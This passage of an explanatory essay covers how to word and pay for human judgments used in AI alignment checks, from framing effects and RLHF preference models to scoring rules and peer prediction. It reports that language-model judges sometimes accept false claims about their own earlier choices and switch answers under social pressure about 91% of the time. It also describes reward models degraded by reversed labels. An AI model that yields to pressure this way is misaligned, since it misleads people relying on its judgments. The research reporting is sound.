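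Many cases are harder to classify. Klein and colleagues describe a 1941 survey in which 62% of Americans said the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. Not allowing something is logically the same as forbidding it, but "forbid" may suggest a law and a punishment, so some people may have been answering a different question. The same doubt applies to the PluriHarms prompts about sabotaging a reactor, whose average harm rating changed with the wording.

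*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) argues that framing effects reflect adaptive ways of judging and not simply irrationality. In ordinary conversation, for instance, someone who describes a programme by the lives it saves is probably recommending it, and it is reasonable for the listener to treat the wording as a recommendation. This is a fair defence of the respondents, but a designer who did not mean to recommend anything still has two contradictory answers.

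### Order and surroundings

What people see around a question also affects their answers. In another of the experiments that Klein and colleagues repeated, people were around 14 percentage points more likely to support letting North Korean reporters into the United States if they had just answered whether North Korea should admit American ones. Neither order is correct. The earlier question reminds people of fairness between countries, which they might not have considered otherwise.

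Answer options can also suggest what is normal. Klein and colleagues asked people how much television they watched. Fewer people reported more than two and a half hours a day when that was the highest option than when it was near the low end of the range. Answers to a question about what share of harmless requests a chatbot may refuse would presumably shift in the same way if some people saw options from 1% to 5% and others saw options from 5% to 25%.

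The apparent source of a text also affects how people judge it. People agreed more with a sentence praising "a little rebellion" when they believed George Washington had said it than when they believed Osama bin Laden had. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since the speaker is a clue to the kind of rebellion meant. But a designer who wants a judgment of the text alone should hide who or what wrote it, as METR did with the code fixes.

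Sometimes one presentation is demonstrably better than another. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions on the same page, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether you win or lose. Only 3% chose that pair, but all 86 people in another group chose it when they were shown the combined bets. If the results of an agent's actions add up, as they do when it manages someone's money, people should see the combined result before they judge the individual actions.

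### Teaching people how to answer

A designer could use the presentation of a question to make answers easier to interpret, instead of trying to keep it neutral. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a simple driving game. A vehicle moves around a grid, loses a point or two with each move, and gains 50 points for reaching its destination. The researchers taught participants these rewards, then showed them pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long, and asked which was better.

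There are at least two sensible ways to answer. One is to compare the points each path has earned, which researchers call its *partial return*. Most methods for learning from human preferences assume that people do this. The other is to compare how much each path has lost relative to the best possible play, which is its *regret*:

regret = best possible score from the start − (score so far + best possible score from where the path ends)

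In an invented example, the vehicle starts six moves from its destination. Each move loses a point, and each coin is worth a point and vanishes once collected. On path A, the vehicle collects three coins while driving away from the destination. On path B, it drives straight towards the destination.

| | Score so far | Best score still available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0 | 41 | 44 − 41 = 3 |
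| Path B | −3 | 47 | 44 − 44 = 0 |

Partial return favours A and regret favours B. An algorithm that assumes partial return will therefore misinterpret answers based on regret, even if the person answering makes no mistakes.

The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards either the partial return model or the regret model. In the first study, the screen displayed each path's partial return or regret, without any instruction to use it. In the second, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised with feedback, and then answered a question that named it, such as which path had the highest "score so far". In the third, only the question changed. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return question was which path had "better immediate outcomes", and the regret question was which path reflected "better decision-making".

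| What changed | People per group | Answers matching partial return (control → steered) | Answers matching regret (control → steered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on the screen | 39–43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| The question alone | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Displaying the numbers worked well, but it requires knowing the reward function, and a designer who already knew that would have little need to ask people. Training also worked, but only training in partial return still made a difference when people moved on to a new game. The researchers suspect that calculating regret was too tiring, and participants did report more trouble concentrating. Rewording the question moved answers ten points towards partial return but had no clear effect on regret, which people already seemed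 to favour.

Most of the studies had only nine or ten people per group. The significance tests treat these people's hundreds of answers as independent, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest. The researchers also dropped many participants for failing attention or comprehension checks, including 33 of 60 in the question study. In the training study, they dropped 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret, so these groups may have differed in more than their training.

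A follow-up shows how hard it is to predict how a question's wording will affect the answers. The researchers added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random exit, so that a good decision can turn out badly. They asked ten people which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping they would take the vehicle's luck into account. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. The question about better decision-making, which was supposed to encourage answers based on regret, produced slightly fewer of them than the neutral question did.

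#### Whose standard the answers then reflect

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. If they succeed, the case for steering people toward one reading of the question is strong. "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous, so people have to choose a reading. When everyone uses the same known reading, the designer can infer their values from their answers with fewer mistakes. In most of the studies, reward functions learned from steered answers produced good driving more often than those learned from unsteered ones.

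People may stop consulting their values and simply apply the rule. An alignment check built on their answers would then compare the agent with the designer's model, and human agreement would add nothing. Participants trained in partial return rated how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better. They averaged 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 for the equivalent question about regret, but they still followed the rule. Nobody should therefore describe their answers as what people prefer, although this doesn't prove that their values changed, because a person can report a score accurately without thinking that it settles which path is better.

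The game cannot show whether training changes what people judge or only how they answer, because the researchers supplied the values along with the rules. A better test would use something people already care about, such as how a car should drive. One group would learn to answer by partial return, another by regret, and a third would get no training. All three would then compare complete journeys with the same start and no random events. The two models always agree on such journeys, so training in either should not change the ranking. If the three groups rank the journeys alike, the training probably changed only how people answer. If the trained groups differ from the untrained one, the training changed what they were judging.

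It would also help to include something the designer's model leaves out, such as a frightened passenger. If untrained people object to the journey and trained people don't, the training has hidden part of what people value.

### What written reasons can check

A common way to check the quality of people's answers is to ask for an explanation. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how much an explanation reveals when the recorded answer is wrong. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and gave written reasons for ten of their choices. For four of those ten, the page asking for a reason showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice.

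Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none of theirs. One participant chose a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, for being specific and accurate.

Wu had language models work out which reply each explanation was about, then checked their classifications:

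| What the written reason referred to | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| The reply the person had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The reply on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

A plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence that the recorded choice is the one the person made. The reasons people gave for swapped choices were also no different in length or timing from the others. Checking for reasons that don't fit the recorded answer could still catch up to 44% of swaps, since people objected or described their original choice in 87 of the 200 explanations for swapped choices. The number of false alarms is unclear because Wu did not classify the explanations for unswapped choices.

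The reasons people give also don't reliably explain what caused their choices. Wu cites an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned the pair's position as a reason, and people cited differences in quality that did not exist.

#### Why a missed swap does not make the first choice arbitrary

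People who don't notice a swap may still have had a real preference, because noticing also depends on memory. Someone may choose the more accurate of two unfamiliar texts for a good reason and then forget which was which, especially when a website they trust tells them they chose the other one. A person who picks at random may also catch every swap if they remember the text well.

People may also notice a swap but not mention it at the time. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation afterwards. The 69 explanations that matched the original choice suggest that participants retained some trace of their first judgment in those cases too.

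Wu argues that silent awareness makes no difference to developers, because the platform records the wrong answer either way. That is true only if something changes the answer after the person gives it, which normally doesn't happen, so 91% is not an estimate of how many recorded preferences are wrong. To find out whether the first choices were arbitrary, researchers would have to show people the same pairs again, which Wu leaves for future work.

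Recording errors do happen, however. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of ratings of AI replies. Researchers found it only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples. Asking raters to confirm and explain their recorded answers would probably not have caught an error like that.

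#### Language models as judges

Wu also tested whether 15 language models would notice a false claim about their own choices. Each model compared 200 pairs, explained its choices, and then received a calmly worded message attributing the opposite choice to it. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

The models could reread their own explanations, which makes catching a false claim much easier for them than for people. When Wu had the models answer with only a letter, without reasons, acceptance of false claims rose significantly in four of the fifteen models. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six models still caught nearly every false claim. Wu concludes that some models were only comparing the claim with their earlier text.

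Social pressure had a much larger effect. When a message correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other reply was much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model switched its choice 91% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may switch less often. Anyone who uses a model as a judge should still start a new conversation for each query and avoid hinting at which answer they expect.

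#### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also trained reward models on about 160,000 human comparisons after randomly reversing some of them. For a small model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies fell by half when 16% of the labels were wrong. For a larger model, it fell by half when 33% were wrong. Accuracy, meaning how often the model scored the preferred reply higher, fell less sharply, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

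The Bradley-Terry model shows why. If a share *s* of labels is reversed at random, and people choose A over B with probability P, then A wins in the recorded data with probability

P′ = (1 − s)P + s(1 − P)

With P = 80% and s = 20%, P′ is 68%. The estimated utility gap drops from 1.39 to 0.75, but A is still ahead. Accuracy depends only on which reply is ahead, so it hardly changes until *s* gets close to one half.

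For the same reason, a reward model that only has to pick the better of two replies can still work well when the gap is halved, as long as the order is right. Wu found that choosing the best of up to 64 replies brought no improvement when half the labels were wrong. But such labels are pure noise, and accuracy had fallen by 17 points, which any developer would notice.

More worryingly, reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is surprising, since a mistake about two similar replies ought to matter less. The test overstates the errors people would make, because someone who guesses on close pairs gets only about half of them wrong. Still, consistent errors on close pairs, such as everyone favouring the longer reply, could do a lot of damage without showing up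 in the overall accuracy.

### Writing and testing a query

Suppose an agent moved a customer's savings into a risky fund without asking, and the fund then rose. "Did the agent do well?" is a bad question because some people will judge the profit and others the decision, just as people judging the drivers could use partial return or regret. Some will compare the agent's action with what a careful adviser would have done, and others with leaving the money alone. A better version states the criterion and the point of comparison: "Given what the agent knew at the time, was it acceptable to move the money instead of asking the customer first?"

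The designer should then write a second version that ought to mean the same, for example by replacing "acceptable" with "unacceptable". If an outcome has a good and a bad side, each version should state both, as in "the agent stops 70 of 100 frauds and misses 30".

Before collecting any answers, a few people from the intended group should read each version of the question aloud, say what they think it means, and explain their answer. Written reasons are weak evidence of why someone chose an answer, but they are quite good evidence of how someone read the wording, for example that "unacceptable" made them think of breaking the law. If the versions differ in substance, the designer has to choose which question to ask. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the wordings for their main question study by voting among themselves, and a pilot of this kind might have worked better.

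In the main study, each person should get one version at random, with the order of the queries and of any options shuffled. Even after shuffling, a habit of picking the left-hand reply distorts the results. If 20% of people always pick the left, and 80% of the rest prefer A, A's share falls to 74%. Researchers can measure and correct for this habit if they record the order each person saw.

If 70% call the action acceptable in one version of the question and 60% call it unacceptable in the other, the majority view depends on the wording. The answer key should mark the query as undecided and not penalise the agent for either answer. Averaging the two to 55% in favour would give a narrow majority that neither version produced. If 90% approve in one version and 75% in the other, the majority approves either way, and the designer should report both figures. Small differences mean little, because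 chance alone can easily produce a gap of 10 points with 100 people per version.

The agent should also answer both versions. If it changes its answer on a query where people did not change theirs, it fails that query, even if one of its answers matches the key.

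## Paying people when their answers have consequences

People can give a careless or dishonest answer even to a well-worded question, because the answer usually has no consequences for them. Economists therefore like to attach money or goods to the answers, reasoning that thinking takes effort and people may not want to share private information, so the experimenter has to make an accurate answer worth giving. *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice* (Hascher, Desai and Krajbich, 2021) mentions some common objections: people may feel they owe effort to whoever pays them for their time, many enjoy talking about themselves, and a small bonus can weaken the wish to do a good job.

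Payment gives people an incentive to answer truthfully only if it depends on their answer in a way that makes the truthful answer the best one for them. A flat fee doesn't do this, because people receive it whatever they answer.

### A price procedure that rewards the truth

The standard way to elicit a price is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure (BDM), published in 1964. The owner of an item states the lowest price she would accept for it. The experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the item for the full offer, even if it is more than she asked for. Otherwise she keeps the item.

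Suppose the item is worth 5 to her. If she asks 7, the result differs from asking 5 only when the offer falls between 5 and 7. She then keeps the item when she could have sold it for, say, 6. If she asks 3, the result differs only when the offer falls between 3 and 5, and she sells the item for, say, 4, which is less than it is worth to her. A false price can therefore hurt her but never help her, whatever her attitude to risk.

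The proof doesn't say how much a false price costs, and the answer is very little. If offers are spread evenly from 0 to 10, asking 7 makes a difference 20% of the time and costs 1 on average when it does, so the expected loss is 0.20. Asking 6 makes a difference 10% of the time and costs 0.50 on average, so the expected loss is 0.05. In general,

expected loss = (price − value)² / (2 × range of offers)

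A seller who honestly asks 5 earns 6.25 on average, and asking 6 instead would reduce her earnings by less than 1%. If she needs a minute to work out whether the item is worth 5 or 6, she has almost no financial reason to do so.

### Paying for a stated probability

Designers sometimes need a belief instead of a price, such as how likely an AI-written fix is to break other code. A *scoring rule* pays people according to the probability they state and what then happens. Under the quadratic scoring rule, someone who states probability *q* receives

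1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens

1 − q² if it does not

If she believes the probability is *p*, her expected payment works out as

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when she reports her actual belief. But the penalty for small errors is again tiny. Someone who believes 0.7 and reports 0.8 loses 0.01 of the 0.79 she could expect from an honest report.

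The quadratic rule also has a flaw that BDM lacks. It rewards honesty only for people who care only about their average payment. A cautious person also wants to avoid a low payment, so she will move her report towards 0.5, because a report of exactly 0.5 pays 0.75 whatever happens. For example, if her satisfaction grows with the square root of the money and she believes the probability is 0.7, her best report is about 0.65.

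Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, remove this problem by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. The experimenter calculates the squared error of the report and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The person wins the prize if the error is smaller than the number. Someone who reports 0.8 for an event that happens has a squared error of 0.04, so she wins 96% of the time. The only outcomes are winning and not winning, so even a very cautious person should want the highest overall chance of winning. That chance has the same formula as the expected payment above, and an honest report maximises it.

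### Paying for one question out of many

Most studies ask each person many questions, and paying for all of them can distort the answers. In *Incentive Compatible Experiments*, Healy describes someone who prefers an apple to a left shoe and a banana to a right shoe. If she gets everything she picks, she may well pick both shoes. People may also bid less after an early win, or balance a risky choice with a safe one.

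The usual solution is to draw one question at random at the end and pay only for the answer to that question. Yaron Azrieli, Christopher Chambers and Paul Healy showed that this is incentive compatible when people's preferences satisfy *monotonicity*, which means that a person prefers one set of answers to another if it gives her something at least as good whichever question is drawn. A false answer gives her something worse if that question is drawn and changes nothing otherwise, so she should answer every question truthfully. They also proved that no other payment rule works if we assume only monotonicity and the questions don't overlap.

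Healy describes three situations in which people violate monotonicity, one of which involves fairness. Suppose a judge is asked twice which of two patients an agent should help, and one of her answers, drawn at random, will decide a real case. She slightly favours the first patient but thinks both deserve a chance, so she names each patient once to give them an equal chance of being helped.

Some people deliberately vary their answers when a question is repeated, even when fairness plays no part, and the same people tend to do this across different tasks. When researchers repeat queries to measure retest disagreement, this deliberate variation looks just like random error. Spreading the repeats out among other queries probably helps.

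The third situation is a list of questions on one page. In an experiment by Alexander Brown and Healy, 52% of people took the risky option in row 14 of a list when any row might determine their payment, compared with 70% when they knew that only row 14 would. When each row appeared on its own screen, in random order, the figures were 59% and 56%. Separate screens therefore seem to fix the problem, although the share of people who switched back and forth between the options rose from 5% to 33%, mostly with minor inconsistencies.

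Paying for only one question also weakens the incentive. With 50 questions, the expected loss from asking 6 for an item worth 5 falls from 0.05 to 0.001.

### When the next question depends on the last answer

A designer can ask far fewer questions by choosing each one based on the previous answers. But if people know this, they may answer falsely to get better questions later. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2020) shows how this can happen in a two-question experiment on beliefs.

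Suppose Bob thinks event A has a 30% chance and event B a 70% chance. He first chooses between a ticket that pays $1 if A happens and one that pays $1 if B happens. If he picks B, the researcher knows he thinks B is more likely. To find out how much more, the researcher makes B less attractive in the second question, offering $1.50 on A or $0.75 on B. If he picks A, the second question offers $0.75 on A or $1.50 on B. The researcher pays out one of the two choices at random.

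| Bob's first choice | Expected payment if the first choice counts | Expected payment if the second choice counts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (honest) | $0.70 | $0.53 | $0.61 |
| A (dishonest) | $0.30 | $1.05 | $0.68 |

In both cases Bob picks B in the second question. Lying in the first question costs him 40 cents if that choice counts, but it doubles what he can win on B in the second. The researcher would conclude that Bob thinks A is more likely, when he thinks B is.

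The same thing can happen when a researcher offers a rising series of sure sums in place of a lottery and stops once the person accepts. Someone who understands the procedure will hold out for a larger sum. Echenique and Prasad propose two remedies. The first is to calculate how long a person with given preferences would hold out, then use the sum the person accepted to infer their preferences. This works only if people are strategic in exactly the way the researcher assumes. The second is to change the payment so that it depends only on the final decision and honesty remains optimal. Each question can then halve the remaining range, so seven questions can locate a value to within 1% of the original range.

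A simpler option is to draw the paid question in advance from a fixed list. The person's answers then can't affect which question counts, so she gains nothing by answering falsely to influence which questions come up. If she never sees the paid question, the researcher can infer her choice from her other answers. For example, if she prefers the lottery to $4 but takes $5 over it, she would also take $8.

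These strategies require people to understand the procedure, and many won't. But judges who answer hundreds of queries have time to notice patterns, and they care about more than money. For example, if only those who answer "no opinion" get a follow-up question about which way they lean, judges in a hurry will learn to pick a side. Giving everyone a second question of about the same length removes this incentive.

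### How people respond to truthful rules

The proofs above assume that people see which answer is best for them and care about small differences in their chances. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) argues that a payment rule should also pass two tests with real people. First, telling people more about the incentives should make their answers more truthful. Second, when people choose directly among the payoffs, without being asked about their beliefs, most should choose the one that is best according to the theory. The binarized scoring rule, the most advanced of the rules above, failed both tests.

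To test it, they needed beliefs they already knew. Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw the probability that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, and then reported how likely red was. The correct answer was on the screen. A report could win them $8, and all of them were told truthfully that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. Groups of about 60 students differed in what else they learned about the payment:

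| What people learned about the payment | False reports, all questions | False reports when the true chance was not 50% | Of these questions, share with reports shifted towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact chances of winning with each report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| How the prize draw works, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
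| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

So people were most honest when they knew least about the incentives. Another group started without the numbers but saw their chances of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

The payoffs may explain why. If the true chance of red is 80%, someone who reports it honestly wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% of the time when it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these chances to 91% and 51%. This lowers her overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, but it can look like a good deal because she loses 5 percentage points in the likely case and gains 15 in the unlikely one. Reporting 50% gives her a 75% chance with either urn, and some students said afterwards that they had stuck to it for that reason. The students' attitudes to risk did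 not predict who misreported.

In the second test, 162 people chose among 11 pairs of chances like these, knowing that red had a 20% or a 30% chance. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When red had a 20% chance, about half chose a more balanced pair and about 20% chose a more extreme one.

The pattern was similar when the students had to update their beliefs after seeing balls drawn from the urn. This takes more thought than reading a number back from a screen, so incentives might have worked better there. When the correct answer was well away from 50%, students who knew their exact chances of winning reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those who knew only that accuracy paid.

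This bias can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which men are more confident than women of winning a tournament. When participants did not see the payoff numbers, men gave themselves a 15-point higher chance of coming first than women with the same performance did. The gap fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant when participants saw the numbers. An alignment check could go wrong in the same way if judges shift their probabilities towards 50%, because an agent that reports well-founded confidence would then look overconfident.

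*Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), a later review by the same economists, concludes that the most popular rules for eliciting beliefs all discourage truthful answers. The economists also tested the quadratic rule themselves and found a similar result to the binarized one. People gave false reports on 39.2% of the uneven questions when they saw the numbers and 25.6% when they did not.

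Hiding the payoff numbers gives better data, but the incentives then do little to make people answer honestly, which is what economists want them for. Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision and increasing the penalty for errors. For example, the designer can ask which of two outcomes is more likely and pay a prize for the right answer. Someone who believes 70% then wins 70% of the time if she is honest and 30% if she is not, a difference of 40 percentage points. Under the binarized rule, misreporting by 10 points lowers her chance of winning by only one percentage point. The designer learns only which side of 50% she is on, but that is often enough for an answer key.

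### Misunderstanding the price procedure

BDM can also fail in practice. Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, gave people a card that they could exchange for $2 and asked for their selling price under BDM. The card had a fixed value, so participants didn't have to construct a preference, yet only about 17% of untrained participants named a price within five cents of $2. Cason and Plott concluded that many had misunderstood the rules and thought they would receive the price they named, as in an ordinary sale.

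Someone with this misunderstanding has good reason to ask for too much. If she values the item at 5, offers run from 0 to 10, and she expects to receive the price she asks, she should ask for 7.5, halfway between her value and the highest offer. Under the real rules, asking for 7.5 costs her only 0.31 on average, so she might never discover her mistake.

*Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (Bull, Courty and colleagues, 2019) broadly replicated the wrong prices, but its further tests did not fit this explanation well. The evidence that people misprice the card is therefore stronger than the evidence about why they do. A strange price may reflect confusion about the procedure and reveal nothing about the person's values. Misunderstanding alone probably doesn't explain preference reversals, however, because people who misread the rules should overprice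 the likely bet too, and participants in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment barely did.

Paying people more reliably does not clear up the confusion. Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, repeated the card task online with 2,575 people, after screening out anyone who seemed inattentive. Each person priced cards worth $1 or $3, with offers of up to $4, $5 or $6. Their chance of being paid for their decisions varied from certainty to zero:

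| Chance of payment | Average error, as a share of the card's value |
|---|---|
| 100% | 51% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 1% | 51% |
| 0.2% | 50% |
| None (hypothetical) | 55% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. But raising the highest offer from $4 to $6 increased the average error for the $1 card by 39 percentage points. A wider range of offers makes errors cheaper, but that can't be the main reason if removing payment altogether made no difference. People may have treated the range as a hint about what prices were normal, as they do with the answer options in a survey.

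When four people competed to sell their cards in an auction with equivalent incentives, 43% of bids came within 10% of the card's value, compared with 31% under BDM. Payment again made no difference. An easier-to-understand procedure seems to improve accuracy more than a bonus does.

### Whether unpaid answers are good enough

With the cards, payment had little chance to help, because the correct price was printed in front of people and no amount of extra thought would improve on it. Hascher and colleagues tested payment on real preferences, using snacks. They randomly assigned people to one of three ways of scoring each snack from 0 to 4. One group simply rated how much they would like to eat it. A second group used the same scale but knew that the researchers might draw two snacks and give them the one they had rated higher. The third group stated in dollars how much they would pay, under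 BDM. Everyone then made hundreds of choices between pairs of snacks, one of which could determine what they received. The researchers counted how often people chose the snack they had scored higher:

| Experiment | Unpaid ratings | Paid ratings | Paid prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 181 people | 78.4% | 76.1% | 71.8% |
| Online, 206 people | 73.6% | 73.2% | 71.3% |

Unpaid ratings predicted choices better than paid prices did, clearly in the laboratory but only barely online. These two groups differed in format as well as payment, however, so the fair test of payment is to compare paid ratings with unpaid ratings. That comparison showed no detectable difference.

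The prices probably did worse because people kept them within a narrow part of the scale. In the laboratory, the average price was $1.09 out of a possible $4, which left many snacks almost tied. Excluding pairs with scores within 0.5 of each other shrank the gap between unpaid ratings and prices from 6.6 points to 2.5. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason, because people took longer over prices than over ratings.

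The result is encouraging for measuring which of several familiar, low-stakes things people like, but it is weaker evidence about judging AI outputs. People know their own taste in snacks, so an honest rating takes little effort, while checking a long research report for errors takes a great deal. The raters also had nothing to gain by making themselves look good, whereas someone who says that an agent should give up her refund to help a stranger looks generous without giving up anything. Hascher and colleagues cite evidence that people behave less equally and more spitefully in experiments with real money, and that they take fewer risks as the stakes rise.

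Other studies are divided. Danz and colleagues cite several in which paid reports of beliefs were better than unpaid ones. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the methods online in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* and found that the complex rules do not always produce better data than simply asking. Drichoutis and colleagues mention an experiment in which people stated higher values when the payment was hypothetical, but a 1% chance of real payment corrected this. If that holds up, a designer who needs real consequences could get them quite cheaply.

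### Which answers about AI can have consequences

None of these experiments paid people to judge AI agents, so applying them to alignment checks takes some argument. The simplest case is a preference about something the judge will receive. A designer can ask people which of two agents should plan their holiday, then draw one query at random and deliver the plan from the agent they chose. This method, which follows the paid ratings in the snack study, gives people a reason to rank the options correctly but not to report accurately how much better one is, because rating the agents 4 and 3 leads to the same plan as rating them 4 and 1.

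Giving a judge the option she prefers works badly as a reward for ordinary chat replies, because she has already read both and gets nothing new. The consequence has to come after the choice. For example, she could read a sample of each agent's work and then receive a full report from the one she picks, or she could let her preferred assistant sort her email for a week. Choices between a basic reply now and a better one in five minutes are easy to make real, because the designer can make her wait for the better one.

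People can be paid for correct factual judgments if someone will later establish the answer. For example, a programmer can earn a bonus for correctly predicting whether a fix will break other code. But the bonus gives her a reason to predict the result of whatever check the study's designer uses. If the check is a set of faulty automated tests, the bonus rewards her for predicting their errors. A careful review of a random sample of the fixes would be a better standard, even if it means paying for fewer answers.

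It is harder to give answers consequences when the judgment is about a rule that affects many people, because no single judge receives the result. *Truth in Consequentiality* (Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, 2012) examines when survey answers are incentive compatible for a similar problem, public goods. An answer can have consequences without any payment if it might influence a decision the person cares about. Suppose a company promises to let its agent read customers' calendars only if most of the people surveyed agree. Saying yes can only make the rule more likely, so someone who wants the rule should say yes and someone who doesn't should say no. The promise has to be true, and people have to believe it. The argument fails with three or more options, because someone may vote for her second choice if her favourite has no chance of winning.

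| Query to the person | Possible consequence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent should do this job for you? | She receives that agent's work | She considers only her own interests |
| Will this fix break other code? | A bonus if a later review proves her right | The review may be wrong |
| Should the agent be allowed to do this for all customers? | The majority answer becomes the rule | People may not believe the promise |
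| Was it wrong for the agent to deceive this customer? | None that rewards a truthful answer | Extra pay cannot make up for a careless answer |

The last row covers many of the queries in an alignment check. No later event will show whether a deception was wrong, and nobody should have an agent harm a stranger to give a judge's answer consequences. Paying judges for matching the researcher's own view would only teach them to guess it. Paying them for agreeing with one another avoids the need for a known answer but creates other incentives. For these queries, a decent flat fee and enough time are probably the best a designer can offer. Bonuses can also do harm, since people may find it offensive to earn one for a moral judgment.

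Even where real consequences are possible, they can change what a judge's answer measures. If an agent has to divide a refund between the judge and another customer, and the judge will really get her share, her answer will show what she wants for herself. Checking whether the agent treats people fairly requires the view of someone with nothing at stake.

A designer who can't tell whether consequences would help can test both approaches in a pilot, telling half of the people that one of their choices will be carried out and asking the other half the same query hypothetically. With 400 people in each half, chance will rarely produce a gap of more than seven percentage points. If the gap is within that margin, hypothetical answers are probably good enough for similar queries. If it is larger, the designer should find out why before treating the answers with consequences as correct, because the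 consequences may have made people more careful or may have confused them.

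## Rewarding honest answers when there is no answer key

There is no answer key for questions such as whether an agent was wrong to deceive a customer, which is why designers ask people. A designer who wants to pay judges for honesty on such questions can only compare each judge's answer with the other judges' answers. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 payment rules that do this. Under these rules, honesty is a judge's best policy only if she expects the other judges to be honest too, a weakness that scoring rules for verifiable events don't have. Lehmann therefore advises against using them when the designer can check answers. Even a small chance of a check is enough for an ordinary scoring rule to work.

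### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest rule pays two judges whenever their answers match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in 2004 for a game in which two players label the same image and score if they choose the same word. Lehmann points out that a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Waggoner and Chen (2014) showed in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that this kind of rule can elicit at most common knowledge.

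The problem is worse when what the designer is looking for is rare. Suppose judges call 10% of an agent's outputs harmful. A judge who sees harm in one output thinks there is a 40% chance that a second judge will call it harmful too. She can then expect to win 40% of the time if she says "harmful" and 60% of the time if she says "harmless", so the rule rewards her for hiding what she saw.

The repair is to subtract the agreement she would get on an unrelated item. She gains a point if her answer matches the second judge's answer about the same output, and loses a point if it matches the second judge's answer about a different one:

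| Her answer | Match on the same output | Match on an unrelated output | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" (honest) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "Harmless" (false) | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

A judge who sees no harm also gains by saying so, though only slightly. Both judges call about 4% of outputs harmful (0.4 × 10%), and the second judge alone calls about another 6% harmful. A judge who finds an output harmless can therefore expect the other to agree 93.3% of the time, so an honest answer earns her 0.933 − 0.9, or about 0.03 points. Someone who says "harmless" every time without reading earns nothing on average.

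An honest judge earns an average of 0.06 points per item. If reading an output takes a minute and her time is worth $15 an hour, a point has to be worth more than $4 for reading to pay better than not reading. She also needs a flat fee, because she will lose points on some items through no fault of her own.

### What the main rules assume

This fix comes from a family of rules called *multi-task* mechanisms, which Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh introduced in 2013. Two older approaches need only one item.

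Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed *peer prediction* in 2005. The designer turns each answer into a forecast of what another judge will say, then scores the forecast. In the example, "harmful" becomes a forecast that the other judge will say "harmful" with probability 40%, and "harmless" becomes a forecast of 6.7%. A judge who sees harm believes that probability is 40%, so the honest answer gives her the best expected score. But the designer has to know these probabilities in advance, and judges can score higher if they all say "harmless", because the forecasts are then nearly perfect. Under the quadratic scoring rule, they would score 0.996 on average, compared with 0.92 for honest judges.

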